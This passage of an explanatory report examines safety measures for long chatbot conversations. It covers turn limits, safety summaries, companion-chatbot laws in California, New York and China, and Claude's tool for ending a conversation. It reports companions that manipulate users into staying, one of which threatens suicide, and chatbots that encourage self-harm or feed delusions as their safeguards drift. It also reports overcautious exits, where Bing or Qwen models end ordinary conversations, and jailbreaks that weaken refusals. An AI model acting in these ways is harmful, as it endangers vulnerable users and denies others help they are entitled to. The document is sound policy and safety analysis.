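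| Design | Earlier replies that may weaken the safeguards | Earlier warning signs |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation without a limit | Remain | Remain, but the model may not act on them |
| Turn limit with no memory | Removed | Lost |
| Turn limit with ordinary memory | Mostly removed | Kept only if the memory happened to save them |
| Turn limit with a safety summary | Removed | Kept in a short note |
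| Rerouting to a safer model | Remain | Remain, and a more careful model reads them |

Combining a turn limit with a safety summary looks best in theory. OpenAI has tested summaries across separate conversations, but it has not reported testing them while also forcing long conversations to restart.

A restart would probably have helped Brooks more than Adam. Brooks's claims about saving the world would have stood out as strange in a new session, without weeks of the model's own encouragement in the context. A teenager who hides his intentions can seem perfectly well in a new session. Even for Brooks, a restart wouldn't have been reliable, given that GPT-5 originally handled only 27% of OpenAI's difficult conversations about psychosis and similar emergencies as intended.

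The limit could also cut off someone who is asking for help. *On ChatGPT Psychosis and LLM Sycophancy* cites a study in which 3% of the chatbot users interviewed said, without being asked, that the chatbot had stopped them from attempting suicide. The researchers collected their data in late 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They also relied on what users told them, so nobody can say how many would have survived anyway. But a limit that ends a conversation in the middle of a crisis, with no one else there, is plainly dangerous.

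The danger is smaller if someone else is ready to step in. The Raines' lawyers argue that a reasonable system would have told Adam to seek help, alerted the authorities and ended the discussion. In August 2025, OpenAI said it did not report self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. It has since let parents link their account to their child's. According to *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), OpenAI may notify these parents when its systems and human reviewers detect signs of acute distress. It also planned to let adults name a trusted contact. These measures work only if a parent or user has set them up beforehand, and an isolated person may have nobody to name.

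A system could decide when to step in by checking the content of a conversation instead of counting its turns. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) tested a language model that reads a whole dialogue and looks for signs that the user is forming a one-sided attachment to the chatbot. The model assesses each exchange five times, and the developer chooses how many assessments must agree before it raises a flag. It sometimes detected a problem in the user's first message, long before most turn limits would take effect. However, the test used only 30 dialogues, all written by Claude, and the signs are likely to be less obvious in real users' messages.

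Clearing the chatbot's context would remove the replies that weaken the safeguards, while a monitor like this could keep its own record of the warning signs. But someone who opens a new chat after a terrible night may be trying to leave that night behind, and the system would have to keep a record of it.

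## Break reminders and time limits for companion chatbots

A system can enforce a time limit without analysing what people write, which it would have to do to look for warning signs. Between November 2025 and July 2026, New York, California and China began to require companion chatbots, which act as a user's friend, partner or confidant, to show messages at fixed intervals. California has since passed a law under which a child's conversation will, by default, stop after an hour.

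### Reminders every three hours

California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Its text, in LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025), requires a company that knows a user is a minor to show a notification at least every three hours during a continuing conversation. The notification must remind the user to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. It must be on by default, but the law does not stop the user from continuing the conversation.

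According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an earlier version of the bill would have required a notice to every user, but the notice would only have said that the chatbot was artificial. New York's S-3008C still takes this approach, with a notice to all users at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours after that, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

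The law firm Davis Polk points out that New York hasn't defined when one interaction ends and the next begins. If a half-hour dinner break counts as the end of an interaction, someone could talk to a companion chatbot all day and see only the notices shown at the start of each interaction.

Three hours is also longer than the average user spends in a day on Character.AI, a large companion service. An analysis of SB 243 for the California Legislature put that average at around two hours, so the average user would not see the reminder even if they did all their chatting in one sitting.

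### China's two-hour reminder

China's internet regulator proposed a shorter interval in a December 2025 draft. According to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction*, two hours of continuous use would trigger a prompt to take a break. The final measures took effect on 15 July 2026 and are translated in full in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa. They still require a message after every two hours of continuous use, but the company only has to remind users to watch how long they have spent, not suggest that they stop.

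The two-hour reminder applies to adults as well as children. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists it among the duties towards users who show signs of dependence, but in the full translation of the rules it is a separate sentence about anyone's continuous use. Dependent users also get a prominent reminder that an AI wrote what they are reading.

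The final rules cover fewer services than the draft did. The Cyberspace Administration of China's draft, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)* (2025), covered services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with people. The final text covers them only if the emotional interaction is continuous. It also excludes customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research, as long as they don't involve such interaction. A homework helper is probably exempt, but it is less clear whether it stays exempt if a student starts confiding in it every night.

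Companies must offer minors a special mode that includes time limits as an option, but the measures don't set the length of those limits. The rules on relationships are much stricter, as companies may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent for any other companion.

### California's hard limit

California went further with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. The legislature had passed it by votes of 39 to 0 and 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported it.

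*SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) limits users under 18 by default to one hour in a single continuous session and two hours a day in total with a company's companion chatbots, starting on 1 July 2027. Only a parent whose account is linked to the child's can change these limits. Eichen and Leong note in *Adam's Law* (2026) that a company must either determine every user's age or apply the protections for minors to everyone.

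| Rule | In force from | Who it covers | What the clock triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York S-3008C | November 2025 | All users | A notice that the chatbot is an AI, at the start and every 3 hours |
| California SB 243 | January 2026 | Users known to be minors | A suggestion to take a break and a notice that the chatbot is an AI, every 3 hours |
| China's measures | July 2026 | All users | A reminder to watch the time, every 2 hours |
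| California SB 1119 | July 2027 | Users under 18, or everyone if the company doesn't determine ages | A stop after 1 hour in a session and 2 hours in a day |

Reminders and limits differ most for people who use a companion often but in short sessions. The next table applies to a user who takes proper breaks between sessions and whose default settings are unchanged.

| A child's intended use in one day | Reminders under SB 243 | Reminders under China's measures | Time allowed under SB 1119 |
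|---|---|---|---|
| One session of 2 hours | 0 | 0 | 2 hours, with a break after the first |
| Three sessions of 90 minutes | 0 | 0 | 2 hours |
| One session of 7 hours | 2 | 3 | 2 hours, with a break after the first |

A child who talks to a companion chatbot for four and a half hours a day, in three equal sessions, would never see a break reminder in California or China.

SB 1119 doesn't define a continuous session, so companies will have to decide how long a break must last before a new hour begins. The daily limit makes this omission less important, but it applies to each company separately, so a teenager with accounts at three companies could talk to chatbots for six hours a day.

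SB 1119 also seems to leave a six-month gap in which California would require neither SB 243's three-hour reminder nor the new limits. It deletes the reminder without giving a later date for the deletion, so the reminder requirement should end on 1 January 2027. The new limits start six months later.

Most other states have no time-based rules for chatbots, or have ones that only require notices. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the dozen state laws that existed before SB 1119. All of them require chatbots to disclose that they are AI, and some require them to repeat the disclosure during long conversations. For minors, the laws generally require companies to give parents tools to manage screen time, which leaves the choice of a limit to the parent.

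### Character.AI's two-hour limit

Character.AI, whose users talk to characters that they or other people have created, had already tried a daily limit. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after forming a romantic relationship with one of these characters. According to Built In, when he suggested that they could die together, the chatbot urged him to "come home" to it. His mother sued the company.

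In December 2024 the company announced a notification that would appear after an hour of use. On 29 October 2025 it said it would limit users under 18 to two hours of open-ended chat a day, reduce that limit over the following weeks, and end open-ended chat for them by 25 November. They could still use the characters in other ways, such as making videos and stories.

In its explanation, the company mentioned regulators' questions about what teenagers might see and about how open-ended chat might affect them even if the content controls worked perfectly. If the conversation itself is the problem, better training and filters won't solve it, because no particular reply is at fault.

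The episode is weak evidence on whether a steady limit works. The two-hour limit lasted less than four weeks and was falling for part of that time. It began at about the average user's daily total, so at first it probably affected no more than the heaviest-using half of the service's teenagers. The company then removed the product it had been limiting. There seems to be no public count of how many teenagers spent the time with other people, moved to another chatbot or got past the age check.

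### What fits into an hour

A time limit controls how much a person talks with a chatbot, and only indirectly what is said. In Salmani and Lewis's tests, about 70% of the decline in safety over 51 replies had happened by the sixth reply. Someone who sends one message a minute would reach the sixth reply in six minutes and the 51st within an hour, so a one-hour limit would do almost nothing to prevent the decline.

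Time limits are better suited to harms caused by time spent chatting, such as lost sleep. OpenAI's parental controls for ChatGPT, introduced in September 2025, include quiet hours for this sort of problem.

A daily limit can also reduce harm from content by cutting the total number of replies, including harmful ones. The Raines' lawyers allege a peak of about 325 turns a day, which would take nearly five and a half hours at one turn a minute. At that rate, a two-hour limit would have allowed 120 turns, about 63% fewer.

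A session limit also does little about drift if the child can return to the same conversation after a break. SB 1119 partly deals with this by switching off persistent memory, which it defines as the use of earlier conversations in later ones. A 15-year-old should therefore usually get a fresh context after the break. SB 1119 makes an exception for stored conversations that users aged 16 or 17 choose to continue, provided the company doesn't use them to build a lasting profile.

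SB 1119 also addresses drift. Before a company gives 16- and 17-year-olds persistent memory by default, it must guard against the "degradation" of its safety measures. Acceptable controls include limits on multi-turn conversations. The law sets no number of turns, which is reasonable because results vary so much between models.

### Whether clocks change what people do

No published trial seems to have randomly assigned people to use a companion chatbot with or without a break reminder or a daily time limit. The closest experiment, on a different topic, is *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026), in which 24 people did short writing tasks with an ordinary chatbot and with six versions that were deliberately awkward to use. One version hid each reply behind a cover and revealed it for 15 seconds at a time.

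All six versions made people feel more ownership of their writing, but increased the workload and made the tasks take longer. This may be worthwhile for a writing assistant, but slowing each exchange with a companion chatbot could increase the time a user spends on it. The researchers also tried making people wait a long time for a reply, but dropped the idea partly because it risked feeling like a punishment. They were not trying to make people use chatbots less, so their results don't show whether a time limit would reduce use.

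Chen and Gero also review research on phones and social media, where goal reminders, time limits and lockouts have reduced distraction and mindless scrolling, though people often found them annoying. These results are encouraging, but people who install such tools usually want to cut down, and a teenager whose companion chatbot stops after an hour because of a state law may not want to.

In 2023, TikTok gave users under 18 a default limit of 60 minutes a day, after which they had to enter a passcode to keep watching. Internal documents that became public in 2024 through a lawsuit by Kentucky show that in the company's tests, teenagers' average use fell by 1.4%, from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. In the same documents, a project manager said that reducing time spent was not the goal.

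TikTok's experience suggests that the reminders required by SB 243 may do little to reduce use. TikTok's prompt appeared after one hour instead of three and required users to do something before continuing, yet it had almost no effect on average use. Chatbots differ from video feeds in ways that could matter. A feed plays the next video automatically, while a chatbot waits for the user to write, so there are more natural places to stop. But users may feel that they are abandoning a chatbot, which is unlikely with a feed. It is hard to say which difference matters more, but a weak reminder probably won't work much better on a chatbot.

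China's limits on video games were much stricter. From 2019, minors could play for only 90 minutes a day, or three hours on public holidays. David Zendle and colleagues tested the effect in a 2023 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, using more than seven billion hours of play from games built with the Unity software. They found no credible evidence that heavy gaming became less common. After the rule, an account was 1.14 times as likely to show heavy play in a given week, but this increase was below the threshold the researchers had set in advance for a meaningful effect.

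The data did not show which players were minors, which weakens the result considerably. Suppose minors were a fifth of all heavy players and the rule halved their number. Heavy play would fall by only 10% overall, and a small rise among adults could hide it. The study is good evidence that the rule didn't transform gaming as a whole, but it doesn't show that a limit fails when the company knows the player's age and enforces it. Some minors may also have played on adults' accounts.

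The last of these problems carries over most directly to chatbots, because a company can enforce SB 1119's limits only on users it recognises as children, unless it applies them to everyone. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) argues that many chatbot bills copy measures that did not work for social media, including age verification, and recommends better parental controls instead. SB 1119 contains both age verification and parental controls. Its limits may work best for children with an attentive parent who has linked an account, and these are perhaps not the children most at risk.

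A proper trial would be quite feasible for a strong limit. If daily use varies between people with a standard deviation of 90 minutes, then by a standard rule of thumb the trial would need about 150 people in each group to detect a fall of half an hour. Detecting a fall of 1.5 minutes, the size of TikTok's, would take nearly 58,000 in each group. Only the companies could easily run a trial that large, but an effect so small would hardly be worth finding. Any trial should also count the time users spend on other companies' chatbots, because a limit could look effective when users had simply switched to them.

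The new laws may produce some data. China's regulators require large companion services to file safety assessments that include how long people use the services. California will require independent audits from 2029 that document how companies tested their protections, although firms with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. The full reports go to officials or stay with the company, so outsiders may learn little.

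### Reminders and lonely users

Reminding users that a chatbot isn't human may do too little good, and it could also do harm. The researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in 2026 that people who seek out a companion chatbot already know this, so reminding them tells them nothing new. For someone who feels that nobody else listens, the message may be painful to receive every few hours. It could also make a user who is attached to a character dwell on the distance between them. Setzer's last exchanges with his chatbot character, as Built In describes them, were about joining it.

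One reply is that this objection applies only to "I am not a person", not to "You've been here for three hours", and a company could test the two statements separately. SB 243 makes that difficult for minors because it requires both in the same notification. China separates them, but it gives the extra reminder about AI to people who show signs of dependence. If Laestadius and Campos-Castillo are right, those are the people it is most likely to hurt.

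Another reply is that leaving a lonely person undisturbed may be worse than interrupting them. The analysis of SB 243 for the California Legislature mentions a survey of 1,000 ChatGPT users in which the few who used it as a companion reported more loneliness and less contact with other people. This is weak evidence of harm, since lonely people have more reason to want a companion. Other studies have found that companion chatbots reduce loneliness. The effect probably depends on whether the chatbot takes up time the person would have spent alone or time they would have spent with friends.

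The case against repeating "I am not human" to adults who chose a companion is fairly strong, at least until somebody tests these reminders, but the case against mentioning the time is much weaker. A hard limit raises a more serious concern, because the hour may run out while a child is describing thoughts of suicide. SB 1119 makes no exception for this, but it does require a referral to a crisis service. If the threat is credible and imminent, the company must also notify a linked parent or offer a direct connection to a helpline. Whether that is enough will depend on how smoothly a company goes from ending the session to offering help.

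### Companions that ask users to stay

A reminder also has to counteract the chatbot's own attempts to keep the user talking. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion when they were between 18 and 25. Thirteen also shared parts of their chat histories. The companions coaxed users into further conversation, claimed to need their care and pushed for a more intense relationship. One threatened suicide when its user suggested ending the relationship.

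The researchers recruited on Reddit, RedNote and Discord and approached people who had written publicly about their relationships, so the study doesn't show how common this is. But it does show that a break reminder may have to compete with the companion. If a message at the top of the screen suggests a pause while the companion below it begs the user not to go, the companion will often be more persuasive. Some products also reward long conversations. Chen and Hiniker describe one, Nika AI, whose characters write a journal entry about their feelings once a conversation passes 50 exchanges.

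All 16 participants were adults at the time, so none of them would have received SB 243's reminder. For minors, limits from outside the product face the same resistance. An analysis of another bill for the California Legislature describes a lawsuit involving an autistic 17-year-old in Texas whose parents tried to limit his time with a chatbot. The chatbot had allegedly encouraged him to harm himself.

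Several of the new rules deal with what the chatbot does when the user wants to leave. When a user asks to exit, China's measures require the service to stop promptly and forbid it to prolong the conversation. SB 1119 requires reasonable measures to prevent a companion from discouraging breaks or telling a child to come back often. It also covers excessive praise, simulated romantic interest and encouraging children to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. Timers can't enforce any of these rules, so companies will have to use training, instructions or a classifier. Ordinary user ratings may be a poor guide, since users who enjoy being begged to stay have no reason to rate those replies poorly.

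New York's second law, S9051B, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, regulates features instead of time. Brinsa's *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (2026) reports that the sponsor's memo describes chatbots that simulate sadness when young users abandon them. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) lists 12 kinds of feature that companies may not offer to minors or to anyone whose age they haven't checked. They include flattery, claims to feel emotions and putting engagement ahead of safety. The state can seek up to $25,000 per violation. The bill's text gives 1 January 2027 as the starting date, though Bot Mutiny also found a news report that gives June.

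The New York law does set one time limit, but it applies to the chatbot's memory. A chatbot may not use information about a minor's health, well-being or personal matters if it learned it more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. This should make it harder for a companion to deepen a minor's attachment over repeated conversations. It could also rule out the safety summaries that OpenAI introduced in 2026 to carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. SB 1119 avoids this conflict by exempting information that a company needs to keep a child safe. Bot Mutiny's account of the New York law mentions no such exception. If there is none, a chatbot in New York may have to ignore the fact that a teenager spoke of suicide the day before.

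## Claude's ability to end a conversation

In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end a conversation. The decision depends on what has happened in the chat, not on its length. Some new laws, by contrast, try to stop companion chatbots from holding on to users who want to leave.

### When Claude may end a chat

According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025), Claude may end a chat when a user has persisted with abuse or harmful requests, several attempts to redirect the conversation have failed, and there is no hope of a productive exchange. It may also end a chat when the user asks it to.

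Claude ends a conversation with a tool, a command that the model can send to the software around it. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025) summarises the instructions that came with the tool in July 2025. Claude had to give an explicit warning before ending a conversation. If the user had asked Claude to end it, they also had to confirm that they understood this was permanent.

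Anthropic tells Claude not to end a chat when users might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. The instructions that Ensign and colleagues describe were broader, telling Claude not to end a chat in any case of potential self-harm, suicide, violent harm or mental health crisis. An abusive user could presumably keep a chat open by claiming to be suicidal. But Claude can still refuse that user's requests, so being fooled does much less harm than cutting off someone who really is suicidal.

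After Claude ends a chat, the user can't send more messages in it. Their other conversations stay open, and they can start a new one immediately. They can also edit an earlier message and continue from there in a new branch, which Anthropic allows so that people don't lose long conversations they value.

A new chat starts with an empty context, but a branch created by editing an earlier message keeps everything before that message. Someone who edits their 40th message leaves 39 earlier turns in place. In Shnaidman's experiment on resets, cutting only the most insistent messages left much of the bias behind, so a late branch may be little safer than the original chat. Branching also lets the user keep rewording a request that Claude has refused.

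Claude has normally refused several times before it ends a chat, so ending the chat is mainly a way to stop the user from persisting. It prevents a harmful answer only if a later attempt would have worked and the user doesn't make that attempt in another chat.

### A feature built for the model's sake

Anthropic developed the feature mainly to protect Claude's possible welfare, rather than users' safety. The company says it is highly uncertain whether language models have moral status, and it regards letting them leave distressing conversations as an easy precaution. In tests before release, Claude Opus 4 avoided harmful tasks and showed what Anthropic called "apparent distress" with real users who sought harmful content. In simulated conversations, it tended to end harmful exchanges when it could. The harmful requests included sexual content involving minors and information that would help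 terrorists.

Training could produce all of this behaviour whether or not the model feels anything. *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, calls Anthropic's approach circular. He argues that Anthropic trains Claude on a document that describes its moral status as uncertain, and so trains it to act as though the uncertainty were real. In 2025, Kyle Fish, a welfare researcher at Anthropic who worked with Ensign on the study of exits, estimated a roughly 15% chance that a current model is conscious. A precaution with almost no drawbacks could be worthwhile even at much lower odds, but users lose out when a conversation is ended by mistake.

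Each purpose also needs its own measure of success. If the aim is to spare Claude abuse, Anthropic should count the abusive messages that reach any of its models, because a user can continue the abuse in a new chat. If the aim is to protect users, it should count harmful replies and find out what happened to the people who received them. Anthropic said the feature has some relevance to safeguards, but its announcement included no measurements of either kind.

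### Wider use in 2026

The feature has spread beyond the first two models. In *Fable and Mythos*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Claude Mythos 5 said in welfare interviews that it wanted to be able to end interactions with abusive users, and that it already could. However, *Section 5*, an online summary of Anthropic's April 2026 safety report on Mythos Preview, lists the lack of such a tool in Claude Code, the company's programming product, among the model's main concerns.

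On 8 October 2026, Anthropic announced a ban, effective 12 November, on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models. According to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026), the company meant the ban only for extreme cases in which users are repeatedly cruel for no discernible purpose. It exempted ordinary frustration, dark fiction and the testing of models.

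Sood (2026) reports in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* that ending the conversation remains the main way to enforce this rule, and that the new wording doesn't explicitly mention banning users. But a general clause in Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lets the company warn, restrict, suspend or cut off anyone it suspects of breaking any of its rules. A suspension would stop a user from continuing in a new chat, which ending a conversation can't do.

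Goa points out that Anthropic has published no figures on how often Claude ends a chat. The company says the vast majority of users will never notice the feature. The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users* reports that when a reporter tried to trigger it, the model kept chatting. That is consistent with a high threshold for ending chats, though one attempt is very little evidence.

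Bing Chat could end conversations long before Claude could. An automated classifier could end one, and the chatbot was also instructed to stop responding whenever there was "confrontation, stress, or tension", according to a version of its instructions that a user posted online. Users complained that it ended conversations too often. Ensign and colleagues think this was probably because Microsoft used the feature mainly to avoid controversial replies.

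Auren, a subscription app for personal growth that runs on Claude, has a more flexible version of this feature. Its model can block a user and set how long the block lasts, with longer blocks for repeated or very serious abuse. Permanent blocks are possible but rare. Unlike Claude's tool, a block covers all the user's chats in the app, so they can't get around it by opening a new one.

### How often models leave when they can

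Ensign and colleagues tested what happens when a model may leave a conversation for any reason. They took real conversations from two public collections, WildChat and ShareGPT, and had three open models respond to every user message. The models could leave by calling a tool, by writing a set phrase, or by answering, when asked after each reply, that they would prefer to switch to a new conversation. The researchers recorded each decision to leave but didn't act on it.

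Models left between 0.28% and 32% of the conversations, depending on the model and the method. The researchers estimate that the real rates would be lower, between 0.06% and 7%, for two reasons. The models were continuing conversations that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or another model had begun, which may have raised the rates by up to four times, and many exits were mistakes.

The inserted question caused most of the problems. Of 8,319 exits by a small Qwen model, 1,852 (22%) were errors. In some, the model had been translating or rewording text for the user and treated the question as more text to process. In others, the user had forgotten to attach a document, and the model mistook the question for the document. Asking the model to think and then confirm its decision caught only 166 of these errors.

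Even the lowest estimate, 0.06%, is high for a product that people use every day. If the model ended conversations at that rate, someone who has 500 a year would have a 26% chance of losing at least one. For that chance to be 1%, the model would have to end no more than about one conversation in 50,000. So if Anthropic is right that hardly anyone will notice the feature, its instruction to use the tool only as a last resort must greatly reduce how often the model ends conversations.

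Some exits that weren't technical errors would still have been bad for the user. The Qwen model sometimes left after a user correctly pointed out a mistake, and wrote that it could no longer be sure of giving accurate information. Models also left conversations about mental health, writer's block and ordinary bodily functions. The researchers worry that a chatbot that leaves a discussion of the body could make people feel needlessly ashamed.

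The decision to leave can also depend on something as trivial as the order of the options. On 59 harmless prompts, a small model, Hermes-3-Llama-3.2-3B, left 59% of the time when the question mentioned leaving first and 11% of the time when it mentioned staying first. A larger Hermes model trained on the same data did not show the smaller model's tendency to leave almost every conversation.

Models that are free to leave also stay in many conversations one might expect them to end. In the researchers' test of 1,630 single messages, about 90% of them harmful requests, the median exit rate was 1.7% for OpenAI's models, 2.2% for Anthropic's and 3.9% for open models. Staying isn't necessarily a failure, since a model can refuse a request and still help with something else.

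The result most useful for safety is about jailbreaks, messages designed to get a model past its safety training. On two small Qwen models, jailbreaks reduced refusals but tended to increase exits. With the most extreme combination of model, jailbreak and method, the model did not refuse but chose to leave in an estimated 34% of cases, compared with at most 2% without a jailbreak. For two of the three methods, the researchers had to estimate this figure by multiplying the rates of not refusing and of leaving for each message, which assumes that the two are independent. Still, the result suggests that an exit could stop some conversations in which refusal has failed.

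### Whether a chatbot should break off from a delusion

Some people want chatbots to end conversations for the user's sake. In *Why AI should be able to hang up on you*, O'Donnell (2025) argues for this when conversations feed delusions or worsen a mental health crisis, and criticises technology companies for largely avoiding such a safeguard. Companies may avoid it partly because an app that makes money from engagement has little reason to send a user away. Harvard's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) describes six kinds of tactic that companion apps use when someone tries to say goodbye, such as suggesting that the user is leaving too soon.

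Claude's feature does very little of what O'Donnell proposes. Someone in a delusion like Allan Brooks's isn't abusive and may not ask for anything that looks harmful. Anthropic's rule also requires several failed attempts at redirection, but a model that agrees with the user never tries to redirect them. If the model does recognise a mental health crisis, under the July 2025 instructions it should stay in the conversation.

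Ending the conversation would interrupt the feedback loop that can strengthen a delusion. The main objection is that an abrupt ending could hurt someone who has come to depend on the chatbot. Ensign and colleagues cite earlier work on robots that discusses the emotional impact of unwanted endings. After weeks of daily conversation, a user might feel that a friend had abandoned them. Someone who believes they have uncovered a dangerous secret might even take the ending as proof that somebody wants to silence them.

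The explanation given to the user could also matter. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Against Treating Chatbots as Conscious* argues that an AI's apparent consciousness could itself trigger delusions. If so, it would be unwise to tell a vulnerable user that the chatbot left for its own well-being. A company that ends a chat to protect the user should say so.

The objection gets stronger as the relationship gets longer. Ending a conversation after ten turns does the user little harm, but the signs of delusion may still be faint. After a month the signs may be obvious, but the user may also have become dependent on the chatbot. This favours milder steps, such as a warning or a short pause, which a company can take early even if it is sometimes wrong. Ensign and colleagues also suggest letting the model stay silent without closing the chat, so that it can start replying again if the user calms down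 or changes the subject, though silence would be a poor response to someone in immediate danger.

### Exits by judgement and exits by count

The table compares Claude's rule with Bing Chat's original limit of five turns per session.

| Conversation | Claude's rule | Five-turn limit |
|---|---|---|
| A student works through algebra for 60 turns | No interruption | 11 forced restarts |
| A user gets a harmful answer to their first message | No protection | No protection |
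| A user keeps repeating a harmful request after refusals | Claude may end the chat | The chat ends after the fifth turn |
| The model encourages a growing delusion | Probably no ending | The context is cleared every five turns |
| A user describes suicidal thoughts | The chat stays open | The limit may cut the user off |

Claude's rule is much better for the student and the suicidal user, but worse when the model is encouraging the delusion. The model decides whether to leave using the same context in which it wrote the bad replies, so the drift seen in long conversations may also weaken its judgement. The tool's description is at the start of the context, and Ensign and colleagues warn that models that handle long contexts poorly may forget it. They did not study how drift affects the decision to leave.

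Suppose a model has a 20% chance of ending a harmful conversation at the first turn. If the chance stays at 20%, the model will have ended 89% of such conversations by the tenth turn. If the chance halves with every turn, the model will have ended only 35% by then and will end almost none after that. The other 65% or so would continue for as long as the user wanted, whereas a turn limit would interrupt all of them.

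In the jailbreak results, the Qwen models became more likely to leave a conversation as they became less likely to refuse, which is a reason to hope that judgement doesn't decline this fast. But a jailbreak often looks like an attack, while a friendly conversation that slides into delusion may contain nothing the model has learned to treat as a warning.

A company could add a high turn limit as a backstop, or let a separate model that wrote none of the replies decide whether to end the conversation. A separate model might be stricter. In Ensign and colleagues' tests, models left more often after a reply from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 than after one of their own, though the researchers could not fully explain why. If this holds more widely, a separate model would end more of the conversations that a drifting model lets continue, but probably also more harmless ones.
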